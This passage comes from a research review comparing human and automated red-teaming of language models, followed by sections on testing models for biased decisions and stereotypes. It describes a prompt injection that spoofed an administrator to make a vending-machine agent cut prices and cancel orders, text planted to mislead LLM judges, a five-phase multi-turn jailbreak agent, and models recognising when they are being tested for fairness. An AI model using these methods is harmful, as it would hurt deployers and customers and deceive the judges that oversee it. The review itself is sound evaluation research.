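Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, despite their result, people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. In both tests, the scenario and the harmful goal were fixed in advance. A human tester might notice that the shop's assistant reads customers' uploaded photos and try hiding text in them. An agent given only the chat box and the product reviews to attack would miss that option.

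Within fixed scenarios, people and GPT-Red found some of the same attacks. OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered a new class of attack, in which text imitates the target's reasoning. People in the public competition also used this attack, and it had the highest success rate, 4.3%, of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

Human skill in the competition was very uneven. The most widely effective template told the agent that it was inside a simulation, and it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One person contributed all 63 versions of it. Large contests may be useful mainly because they attract a few people like this, which would also explain why a crowd can succeed everywhere when most individuals don't.

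The model testers use to develop attacks affects whether those attacks work on other models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks collected from the Qwen model worked on Opus. A team that develops attacks on a cheap, weak model may therefore find none that work on a strong one, even if the strong model has vulnerabilities.

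The same caution applies to OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.6, which was trained on attacks from GPT-Red. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red now succeeds against it less than 4% of the time, and none of the old human attacks work. But GPT-Red is the attacker that GPT-5.6 was trained to resist, and the old human attacks are a fixed list, like the one GPT-5 Mini passed before the search found attacks that worked. Neither result shows how GPT-5.6 would fare against new human testers.

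### From a simulation to a real vending machine

GPT-Red also attacked a working business, an AI-run vending machine that the company Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. The agent in charge, Vendy, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation that closely matched it. GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation before sending its attack to the real agent.

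It achieved all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to make Vendy order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack included false information that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

Unlike the scenario scores, this test shows that the attack worked outside the environment where GPT-Red developed it. Success was also easy to establish by checking whether a price had changed, without relying on an LLM judge's reading of a conversation.

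But the test covered only one system and three goals, and no human testers tried the same task, so a person might also have managed it by sending Vendy a few persuasive messages. The simulation also helped considerably. An outside attacker would usually have to experiment on the real agent, where dozens of failed attempts might attract attention. The company that runs an agent can build such a simulation, so the result is better evidence of what a developer's own testing could find than of what a stranger could do.

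### Text planted for the judge

An LLM judge that reads a transcript also reads any text the attacker planted in it. A malicious product review could contain an instruction for the shop's AI assistant and a claim, meant for the judge, that the conversation has already passed inspection. If both work, the assistant follows the attacker's instruction and the judge marks the conversation as safe.

Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), studies text that misleads LLM judges. It separates direct commands to the judge from attacks that shift the verdict by changing the content under review. To find such texts, Maloyan built a program that repeatedly makes small token changes, rewords whole sentences and keeps the versions that work best. The program needs access only to the judge's output.

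The program's attacks succeeded most often against Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, with a success rate of up to 73.8%. Open models were consistently easier to mislead than commercial ones such as GPT and Claude. Attacks developed on one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time, so an attacker may not need access to the judge that a testing team uses. The judges in these experiments graded the quality of answers, and a judge that looks for safety failures might react differently.

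Maloyan then replaced the single judge with a committee that decides by majority vote. Committees of five to seven models from different families lowered the success rate by 47 to 55 percentage points, and with seven models it was 19.3%.

The Condorcet jury theorem does not explain the improvement. It states that a majority vote becomes more accurate as a group grows, provided that each member is right more than half the time and that members make their mistakes independently. Gemma-3-4B resisted only 26.2% of the attacks, and when members are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. If seven judges were each fooled 73.8% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would be fooled about 92% of the time.

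Maloyan concludes that the gain comes from the variety of models in the committee. An attack tuned to one model's weaknesses may fail on another, and some members may be harder to fool. If seven independent judges were each fooled 35% of the time, the majority would be fooled about 20% of the time, close to the 19.3% in the thesis. The improvement is large partly because it is measured against the 73.8% rate for the most vulnerable open model. This comparison doesn't show that the committee is better than its best member alone, and running seven judges costs far more than running one good one.

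This result seems to conflict with *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where combining judges helped little because they tended to fail on the same replies. Planted text may differ because it exploits weaknesses that vary between models, so other judges can outvote the one it misleads. An attacker who tuned the text against the whole committee might do better. Nasr and colleagues repeatedly got past detectors, even when several were combined.

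Keeping the planted text away from the judge is often simpler. In the public competition, the LLM judge received the transcript without the attacker's text, and a program separately checked the agent's actions in 39 of the 41 scenarios. This works well when the failure is a refund or a deleted file, but not for the outdated returns page, because a judge has to read the documents to know whether the answer is right.

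## Which methods find jailbreaks?

Automated methods probably find more jailbreaks than people working by hand, mainly because a program can keep trying long after a person would give up. It is much less certain that they find more kinds of jailbreak. The largest comparisons are only indirect evidence, because they mostly tested attacks other than jailbreaks.

### People with and without automation

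Crucible is a website where people practise attacking AI systems. A user solves a challenge by obtaining a secret string that the system is supposed to withhold. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who worked entirely by hand.

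These rates count each user once per challenge, however many attempts they made. Fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. "Automation" covers any program that sends messages, so many of these users may have written a short script instead of using a testing agent.

The platform used a cryptographically signed token, not an LLM judge, to check whether an attack had worked. A user can't get the token from a reply that merely looks like a success. LLM judges helped decide which sessions were automated, but they often disagreed. GPT-4o flagged 881 sessions and Claude 3.7 flagged 580. Mulla and colleagues think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

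The paper describes only one of the challenges, bear4, as a jailbreak, but its aim was to extract protected text from the model's instructions, not to get help with something harmful. Most of the other challenges involve extracting secrets, controlling the model's exact output or misusing tools connected to the model. The table shows a selection of the challenges, with the number of automated users estimated from the paper's rounded percentages.

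| Challenge | Goal | Solved by hand | Solved with automation | Automated users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | Get protected text past the safety rules | 84% | 95% | about 39 |
| whatistheflag | Extract a secret from the model's instructions | 71% | 100% | about 20 |
| puppeteer3 | Make the model output a particular phrase | 52% | 72% | about 34 |
| turtle | Make an agent run a forbidden command | 8% | 75% | about 4 |
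| squeeze2 | Extract a secret despite a limit on reply length | 57% | 50% | about 6 |
| librarian | Extract hidden data from a database | 41% | 25% | about 4 |

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. The five exceptions may be due to chance, since few users automated any of them. Automation's lead on bear4 is also uncertain, because about four more failures among its automated users would have closed the gap.

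Users chose their own methods, so skill may account for part of the overall difference. Someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about security than the average user, and might also have solved more challenges by hand. The choice of challenge doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the published rates imply that users working by hand would still have solved only about 48% if they had attempted the same mix of challenges as users who automated. Researchers would have to assign methods at random to separate the effect of skill from that of method.

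Automated users also made far more attempts, which is an advantage of automation. The paper gives an average of 8 attempts in a manual session and 472.5 in an automated one. The second figure can't be the average for all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain more attempts than the whole dataset. The totals imply an average of about 72. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 15% in 8 attempts and 77% in 72. Sessions were classified as automated partly by their number of attempts, so the data can't fully separate the effects of automation and persistence.

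When people succeeded by hand, they were faster than programs. The median solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, partly because few people would write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes. On whatistheflag4, another secret-extraction challenge, people took 3.9 minutes and programs took 25.8. One user solved the first challenge in that series on the twelfth attempt by presenting the secret as the answer to a guessing game. A program needed 614 attempts to extract the hidden data from popcorn, a database challenge. The paper reports that automation was twice as fast as manual work on popcorn, but its results show no manual successes on that challenge.

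Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise attacks and then use programs to test variations of them. Their results don't directly support this, because users who mixed manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of challenges, compared with 76.9% for users who only automated. But users may have mixed methods mainly after their first approach failed, which would make the combination look worse than it is.

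### Agents without a human operator

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could solve 70 Crucible challenges on their own. Each model received the same description and starter code as a human user, then wrote and ran Python programs to attack the system. Each run allowed up to 100 steps, and most models had ten runs per challenge. The platform again checked the flags.

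Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, solving 43 challenges at least once and succeeding in 46.9% of its runs. Its success rate was 65% on easy challenges, 32% on medium and 14% on hard ones. It succeeded in 62% of prompt injection runs but only 26% of runs where it had to exploit the surrounding software.

The paper also gives human results for 27 of the challenges. People collectively solved all 27, while Claude solved 19. As in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, this compares many people with a single attacker, and some of the people probably used programs too.

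Models and people didn't always struggle with the same challenges. On extractor2, 99 of 444 people succeeded and no model did. On turtle, 4 of 69 people succeeded, and three models each succeeded in one run out of ten. One of the three was a small Llama 4 model that succeeded in 1% of its runs overall, so a weak attacker can occasionally find something that most stronger ones miss.

AIRTBench claims that models were more than 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges, which almost certainly exaggerates the difference. Crucible measures the time from a user's first attempt to the solution, including any nights and weekends in between, and AIRTBench probably measured human times the same way. For example, people took an average of 41.6 hours on bear4, although the median manual solution across all challenges in the Crucible study took under two minutes. The AIRTBench scores probably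 understate what today's agents can do, since all 12 models date from 2025 or earlier.

Agents can now assemble an attack from a short description of the goal. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt. Its attack success rate against Meta's Llama Scout was about 85%, with no human-written code. But this is a case study of one target by the agent's developer, Dreadnode. The company also runs Crucible, and its researchers wrote both studies above, so it has an interest in showing that automation works.

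### Is an equal number of queries fair to people?

Giving both sides the same number of queries removes the advantage of volume. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its program starts from a curated set of prompts, has a language model write new ones, and repeatedly alters them. It keeps prompts that expose a weakness or add variety to the collection.

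The program found 47 vulnerabilities that passed validation, while three AI safety experts found 12. A set of fixed attack templates found 18, and AdvPrompter, an existing automated attack, found 23.

The study has no category for jailbreaks. Its six categories include deliberately performing badly, misusing tools and gaming a stated measure of success. Some of the prompts may have worked the way jailbreaks do, but the result doesn't show who would find more ways to make a model give forbidden help.

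An equal query budget may also be unfair to people. The budget seems to have been 1,000 prompts, which the program could run in under ten minutes at its reported speed. Three people would each have to write about 333 prompts, which would take five and a half hours at one a minute and leave little time to read the replies or think. The paper doesn't give the experts' working hours, so it isn't clear whether they used all their queries.

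A comparison at equal cost might favor the program over people even more. The program cost about $12.50 per vulnerability, or about $590 for all 47. At $75 an hour, $590 would buy roughly eight hours of an expert's time, less than half the combined time three experts would need to write 1,000 prompts at one a minute.

The scoring may have been a bigger disadvantage for the experts. The program wrote prompts for each of the six categories and used the scores for those categories to improve them. An expert who found a different kind of failure would have got no credit for it. Fixed templates beat the experts, which is odd because the standard attack text never worked on GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The conditions may have suited the experts badly, and with only three of them, the result also depends heavily on who they were.

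### Why conversations are a harder test

A conversation tests an attacker's ability to plan and adapt in a way that a single message can't. For example, a customer who wants a shop's assistant to write fake reviews could start with a harmless question about what makes a review convincing, then work towards the real request over several messages. At each turn she has to interpret the last reply, decide whether to press on or back off, and keep her story consistent. If she asks too bluntly, the refusal stays in the conversation and may make the assistant more cautious.

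In the comparisons available in 2024, people found jailbreaks for many more requests than automated attacks did. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, experienced testers attacked four systems trained to resist jailbreaks. Up to three people tried each of 240 harmful requests, with at most 30 minutes per person. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on three of the systems. On those three, the share of requests on which people succeeded was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the share on which at least one of these attacks worked. On the fourth system, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although earlier automated attacks had all scored 0%.

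The automated attacks could send only one message, while about 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one. The study therefore can't separate the effect of human skill from the effect of being able to hold a conversation, and the paper warns against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. The results do show that automated tests can be a poor guide to how well a system resists people. The system that had scored 0% resisted automated attacks better than one of the other systems did, but people found it easier to break than that system.

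Automated attackers can now hold conversations too. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, built an agent that works through five phases:

1. Build rapport with the target.
2. Find out what it refuses to do.
3. Point out inconsistencies in its refusals.
4. Present the request as part of a legitimate task.
5. Ask for the harmful details.

After each reply, a language model estimates how firmly the target is refusing, how cooperative it is and how much it has disclosed. The agent uses these scores to decide when to change phase. It can take up to 15 turns. It attacked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one request from each of seven categories of harm. The researchers repeated all 42 attacks three times.

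A panel of three LLM judges then checked whether each answer was complete, contained real information and gave specific details. The agent succeeded in 97.6% to 100% of attacks when an answer had to meet at least one of these criteria, and in 66.7% to 78.6% when it had to meet all three. Both results depend on the judges' accuracy, and one of the judges, Gemma 3 12B, was also one of the targets.

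The success rate under the looser definition fell to about 29–36% when the researchers stopped the agent after the second or third phase. It returned to 97.6% when the agent could also recast the request as a legitimate task. The later phases matter, but stopping early removes both turns and techniques, so the experiment can't show whether a longer conversation would have been enough without the later techniques.

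*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested an attacker that remembers its earlier attempts, while the target treats each message as the start of a new conversation. The benchmark's 21 scenarios cover jailbreaks and other attacks on agents. The attacker succeeded 0% to 1% of the time with its first message and 8.3% to 19.0% when it had 15 rounds.

This is weaker evidence that attackers learn from their failures than it appears. An attacker with an independent 1% chance of success in each round would succeed at least once in 15 rounds about 14% of the time, without learning anything. The right comparison would be with 15 attempts by an attacker that couldn't see the earlier replies.

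These 2026 figures aren't directly comparable to the 70.4% that people achieved in 2024, because the targets, requests and judges differ. But they show that an automated attacker no longer has to rely on a single message, which was its main disadvantage in the earlier study.

### Many successes can mean one weakness

Suppose a testing agent gets the shop's assistant to write fake reviews by asking for 50 different stories in which a character reads one aloud. All 50 successes probably come from one weakness, which is that the assistant doesn't apply its rule to fiction. One way to check is to fix that weakness and rerun the 50 attacks. If none of them works, they probably all relied on it. A human tester who succeeds only twice, once with a story and once with a translation exercise, may have learned more about the assistant.

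The experiment by Wei and colleagues shows how a count can hide this problem. Their program normally has to find failures in most of the six categories. Without that rule, it found 44 vulnerabilities, down from 47, but they came from only two categories. Removing a separate rule that kept the prompts different from one another reduced the total to 39 and the number of new attack patterns from 12 to 6. Without a limit on the number of prompts, the program found only five more vulnerabilities, although its reported efficiency implies that it used about 4,700 prompts instead of 1,000.

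Two agents with similar success rates can succeed on different requests. *AJAR* (2026) compares two multi-turn agents on the same 200 requests from HarmBench. The newer agent succeeded on 76% and the older one, X-Teaming, on 65%. Both succeeded on 105 requests, the newer agent alone on 47, and the older agent alone on 25. A team that replaced the older agent with the newer one would have missed those last 25 successful attacks.

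Some of those 25 may be due to chance, because an agent that fails once may succeed on another try. The newer agent's advantage has a clearer explanation. In 36 of its 47 unique successes, it had deleted part of the conversation and continued from an earlier message, so the target no longer saw what it had refused.

Jain and colleagues report that three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many unique successful attacks as the best one alone. Three attackers also make more attempts than one, so running the best attacker three times might have produced part of the same gain.

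An average success rate can hide a serious weakness. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded on average 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4. But in one scenario, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. A developer who looked only at the averages would have no reason to investigate that scenario.

Automated attackers have long lacked variety. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that they often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. To address this, OpenAI had one model think of many specific goals and trained another to achieve them. The attacker earned one reward for achieving its goal, which discouraged original but useless attacks, and another for using an attack unlike its previous attempts, which discouraged repetition.

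*AgenticRed* (2026) uses an evolutionary process to design whole attack systems, and reports a 44% attack success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5. Five people checked 200 outputs and found that the LLM judge was right about 91% of those it had flagged as successful attacks, so most of the reported successes are probably real. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaking research, lists mode collapse as the method's limitation, meaning its attacks tend to settle into a few patterns.

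Measures of variety often compare the wording of attacks, which is also a weakness, because two attacks can use quite different words and still exploit the same flaw. The attacks that Jain and colleagues generated had little textual similarity to those in existing benchmarks, which is good evidence of new wording but not necessarily of new flaws.

Using varied methods helps even when a team only wants to find one weakness. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) reports that none of the six jailbreak tools tested worked against agents built from every combination of models and software. In many cases, three of the tools did worse than sending the harmful request unchanged, possibly because their odd-looking text made the attack easier to detect.

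Human testers can also add variety. Feffer and colleagues found that people use judgement to devise an attack strategy from the context of a test, whereas agents usually need detailed instructions about attack methods. GPT-Red, however, discovered an attack method itself. Agents can apply attack methods through almost any interface, while human testers mostly work with simple interfaces.

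## Which methods find biased treatment?

Programs are the best way to find unequal decisions, because they can send a model thousands of matched applications and count the results. Detecting stereotypes and insults is harder to automate, because it can take knowledge of a particular place or group that many people also lack.

### Why one letter can't show bias

Suppose the shop uses a language model to screen job applications. A tester submits each of 1,000 applications twice, once under a name typical of group A and once under a name typical of group B, with everything else unchanged. The model recommends 300 applications under the A names and 240 under the B names, a gap of six percentage points.

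Reading the rejection letters would probably reveal nothing. The model also rejected 700 applications under the A names, so a letter telling a B applicant that she lacks experience looks like hundreds of others. The totals allow several breakdowns of the paired decisions, and this is one of them:

| | B copy recommended | B copy rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy recommended | 200 | 100 | 300 |
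| A copy rejected | 40 | 660 | 700 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The model treated both copies alike in 860 pairs. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no decisions, uses only the other 140. If the names made no difference, about 70 of those would go each way. The test statistic is:

(|100 − 40| − 1)² / (100 + 40) = 24.9

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. With these totals, the statistic exceeds 3.84 however the pairs divide. It would be 6.4 even if the model never recommended both copies of an application.

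A single split pair is weak evidence of bias, since 40 of the 140 split pairs favoured the B name. The model may also give different decisions on identical applications. Submitting some applications twice under the same name shows how often that happens.

Smaller gaps take more pairs to find. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 6,006 real job advertisements, with four pairs of invented candidates for each. Each model therefore assessed 24,024 pairs, in which the two candidates were identical except that one had a typically Black American name and the other a typically White one. Google's Gemma 4 favoured the Black names by 0.67 percentage points, and treated the two candidates differently in only 547 pairs. In a test of 1,000 pairs, it would have done so in about 23, favouring the Black name in roughly 15 and the White name in roughly 8, which is too few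 to rule out chance.

The direction of the gap also varied. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, compared with the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap, although two of the nine results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. A tester who looked only for discrimination against Black applicants would have missed the gaps in the newer models. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 is the only older model they tested.

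### Choosing what to vary

A program that changes only the names in its test cases can detect only the effects of names. Someone has to decide whether to also vary age, dialect, religion or gaps in employment, and each of these needs its own pairs of test cases.

A language model can suggest some of these choices. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gives a model 30 sample applications and asks which details might affect the decision. The model also writes instructions for adding each detail to an application and for removing it. The program then produces pairs of applications, sends them to the target and runs McNemar's test on the decisions. It starts with a small batch, drops suggestions that look unlikely to reach significance, and tests the rest on more applications. It also sets a stricter threshold for each suggestion, because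 testing many of them makes a false positive more likely.

The researchers ran the program on seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found effects of gender and race that people had already identified by hand, as well as effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing that the earlier manual work hadn't covered.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to find biased treatment, as Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions show. Adding one sentence saying that the applicant belonged to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model called the applicant's debts a decisive problem in one and said good credit outweighed them in the other. Across the pairs where the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

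The program discards any detail that the target cites as a reason in more than 30% of cases, because Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for hidden biases. A team looking for any unequal treatment should keep those results. About a third of the findings are also uncertain, because their 95% confidence intervals include zero. Even a real effect isn't necessarily unfair. Spanish fluency may be a good reason to hire someone for a job with Spanish-speaking customers, so people still have to decide which differences are acceptable.

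### When the test creates or hides the gap

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles per field and asked for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference between groups.

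Across five models, the estimated gap between Black and White names in yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points in one direction to 0.2 in the other. One of those models, Qwen3.5, favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the study by Gao and colleagues. Both results can be right, because an average over five models can hide a gap in one of them, and the studies used different applications.

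A null result is not very informative unless the test could have found a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to the triage rankings. Their analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was so uncertain that the true value could have been zero. The test can therefore detect large gaps reliably, but not gaps as small as those researchers disagree about.

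Showing models otherwise identical applications side by side did not work as a test for bias. Models shown one profile under four names ranked all four equal every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties aren't evidence of special handling of race. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models called these comparisons a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the candidates varied in quality. To learn how a model ranks real applicants, a tester therefore has to vary the qualifications too, and balance them so that each group's are equally strong.

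Mistakes in that balancing can look like bias. In one part of the study, the applications with Black names happened to be weaker, so Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower when the researchers reworded the instructions. The effect shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications. Candidates also gained 0.11 places from being listed first. That effect is at least as large as any the study measured for race, although the difference between the two is within the margin of error.

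### Stereotypes that take local knowledge

A paired test only works when there is a detail to vary and a decision to count. Many stereotypes appear in stories, jokes and advice, where there is no decision to count, and a tester who doesn't know the stereotype won't think to look for it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a large test of this kind in late 2024, described in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). In the first of two rounds, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tested four models in person. They worked in English and in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai or Vietnamese. In the second, 308 people from seven countries took part online, and the organisers added Tamil. Participants had to write as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the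 model. Trained annotators then decided which of the flagged outputs were biased.

| Round | Outputs flagged | Upheld by annotators | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

Annotators upheld about the same share of flags from in-person participants (60%) as from online participants (61%), although the report describes only the in-person group as experts. The experts submitted about 41 flags each, compared with 10 for each online participant.

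IMDA interprets the higher share in regional languages as a sign that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but notes that other factors may have contributed. But these are shares of the outputs that testers flagged, so they measure how often annotators agreed with testers, not how often the models were biased. Different annotators also reviewed the English and regional outputs, and their standards may have differed. The models included Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, so the counts provide little evidence about current models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) doesn't update the counts, because that year's event tested for data leaks.

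The examples are more informative than the totals. One tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk man an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. None of the dialogue is insulting, and a reader who doesn't recognise the ethnicity of the names or know the local stereotypes would see nothing wrong.

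One conversation can't prove that the model is biased, because a model that assigned those three names at random would produce the same match one time in six. Once a person has spotted the pattern, a program can repeat the request a few hundred times and count how often the model assigns each crime to each group.

Recognizing other examples requires knowing the language. A Thai tester told a model that an idiom about an old chicken and a snakehead fish describes a stubborn old woman. The model repeated this false and derogatory explanation, although people often use the idiom for someone who has become clever through experience. Anyone judging the reply from a literal translation would probably have accepted it.

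Some of the flags are less convincing because several prompts forced the model to choose between two groups, for example by asking which was more likely to commit a crime. IMDA acknowledges that the model may have picked whichever group came first and suggests reversing the order to check. This is a sensible check, since Vohra and Ravikiran measured an effect of list order.

Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Annotators struggled to label borderline outputs as either harmful or not harmful, and the share of flags they upheld varied greatly between countries. In the in-person round, each country had one appointed annotator for its own language, which left little opportunity to measure whether two qualified people would agree.

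LLM judges could take over some of this work, but their reliability varies by language. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a judge disagreed with human labels on more than 5% of outputs in six of ten languages. For *IndicSafe* (2026), 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 outputs about South Asia, and GPT-4o's agreement with their labels had a kappa of 0.64. Both figures cover safety in general, and bias may be harder to judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a judge that assessed "cultural sensitivity" in several languages but sometimes checked for stereotyping and sometimes only for any mention of the culture.

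### Are people always better at recognising insults?

Language models sometimes recognise insults at least as well as people do, and it matters a good deal which people do the judging. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 175 social media comments that were ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) and 25 that weren't. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models to rate how ableist each comment was, from 1 to 10. The table gives the average ratings.

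| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.49 | 1.78 |

On the ableist comments, Llama and GPT-4 came closer to the disabled raters than the non-disabled people did. Gemini was further away because it underrated the harm. On the other comments, the non-disabled people matched the disabled raters almost exactly, while Claude and Llama rated harmless remarks too harshly. One comment pointed out that a word is a slur and hurts people with dwarfism. Disabled people rated it 1.33, while Claude rated it 6.6. A moderation system that used Claude's ratings might remove posts that object to abuse.

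Similar averages can also hide disagreement about individual comments. In a separate rating of toxicity, disabled people gave 9.67 to a remark that autism is a gift because it makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The tasks also differed slightly, because the people received definitions of toxicity and ableism and the models didn't. All four models are now old.

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) had 110 disabled people with relevant training mark ableist language in short stories about people who shared their kind of disability. They combined the marks into one set of annotations per story and had GPT-4o produce another. They then showed both sets to just over 100 other disabled people, who believed both came from an AI. These participants agreed with each set about 72% of the time, but 44% preferred GPT-4o's overall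 and 23% the human one.

Participants rated only the sentences that each set had marked, so the study can't show what GPT-4o or the humans missed, or whether GPT-4o finds more ableism. The preference for GPT-4o seems to have come largely from its tidier format and more consistent style. GPT-4o had also written the stories and drafted summaries of the human explanations, which the researchers then edited. Still, the result suggests that people from the affected group don't always reject a machine's judgement.

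### Disagreement without error

The people who marked the stories often disagreed, even though they had the same kind of disability as the character. Agreement within the seven groups, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.40. In one story, a blind woman feels a sense of accomplishment as her coffee brews. A third of the participants who reviewed that sentence called it ableist, mainly because it treats an ordinary task as an achievement.

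Whether a sentence is demeaning depends partly on how it affects the people it describes, so reviewers may disagree even when they answer honestly and carefully. Someone who has heard the same "compliment" many times may judge it differently from someone who has never heard it. By contrast, when reviewers disagree about whether a reply contains working malware, at least one of them is wrong, and running the code would settle it.

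DICES, an older collection of ratings, was designed to preserve such differences. It contains 1,340 chatbot conversations and more than 2.5 million safety ratings (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Its creators balanced the demographic groups among the raters and treated disagreement as diversity rather than bias to remove (*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, 2024).

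Most datasets keep only the majority's answer. Suppose 100 people rate a joke about a minority, and 20 of them belong to that minority. If 16 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80 find the joke insulting, only 24% of all raters object. The majority label is therefore "harmless", although 80% of the minority raters found the joke insulting. If a team asked only five of the 100, chosen at random, the majority label would be "insulting" about 9% of the time.

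Testing an LLM judge against that label counts flagging the joke as a false alarm and passing it as correct. Keeping a separate rate for each group, along with the number of raters, would avoid this.

Not all disagreement deserves that treatment. The DICES paper says that researchers still need better ways to separate sincere differences from careless ratings, unclear instructions and bad test items. It helps to check whether the difference follows group lines across many items, since carelessness alone shouldn't produce a consistent pattern. Disabled participants in the study by Smith and colleagues also had low agreement with one another, which is a reason not to ask one member of a group to speak for the rest.

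Researchers differ on how much LLM judges add to this problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that they tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing people with them could hide real differences of opinion. But *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) tested three models on four datasets and found that they didn't mainly side with particular demographic groups. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with a rater was how much the human raters disagreed about the item. This eases the concern about systematic favouritism, but it also means the models' labels are least dependable on contested items.

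### Judges with biases of their own

A judge that applies different standards to different groups can create a false gap in treatment or hide a real one. Suppose a chatbot insults two groups equally often, in 10% of its replies about each. If the judge catches 90% of the insults aimed at one group and 60% of those aimed at the other, the reported rates will be 9% and 6%. The chatbot will seem to treat the first group worse, but only because the judge misses more of the insults aimed at the second.

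*Rating the Raters* (2026) found that language models applied uneven standards when they rated how hateful comments were. Its statistical model estimates how hateful each comment is and how strict each rater is in general, then checks whether the rater's strictness changes when a comment targets a particular group. Most language models had a higher threshold than expected for rating comments about gay people as hateful. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had a higher threshold than expected and the less capable ones a lower threshold.

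A judge's overall accuracy does not show whether it treats groups differently. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge matched 86.4% of 7,838 human labels. It called 748 harmless texts hateful and missed 270 hateful ones, so it was too strict on average. A judge that is too strict overall can still be too lenient about one group. To check for this, a team has to calculate precision and recall separately for each group, which requires enough human labels for each.

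Judges may also respond to who wrote a text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias, including gender and race, and found that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several of the 12. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), telling judges the author's age systematically changed their verdicts, but labels for gender and ethnicity had no consistent effect.

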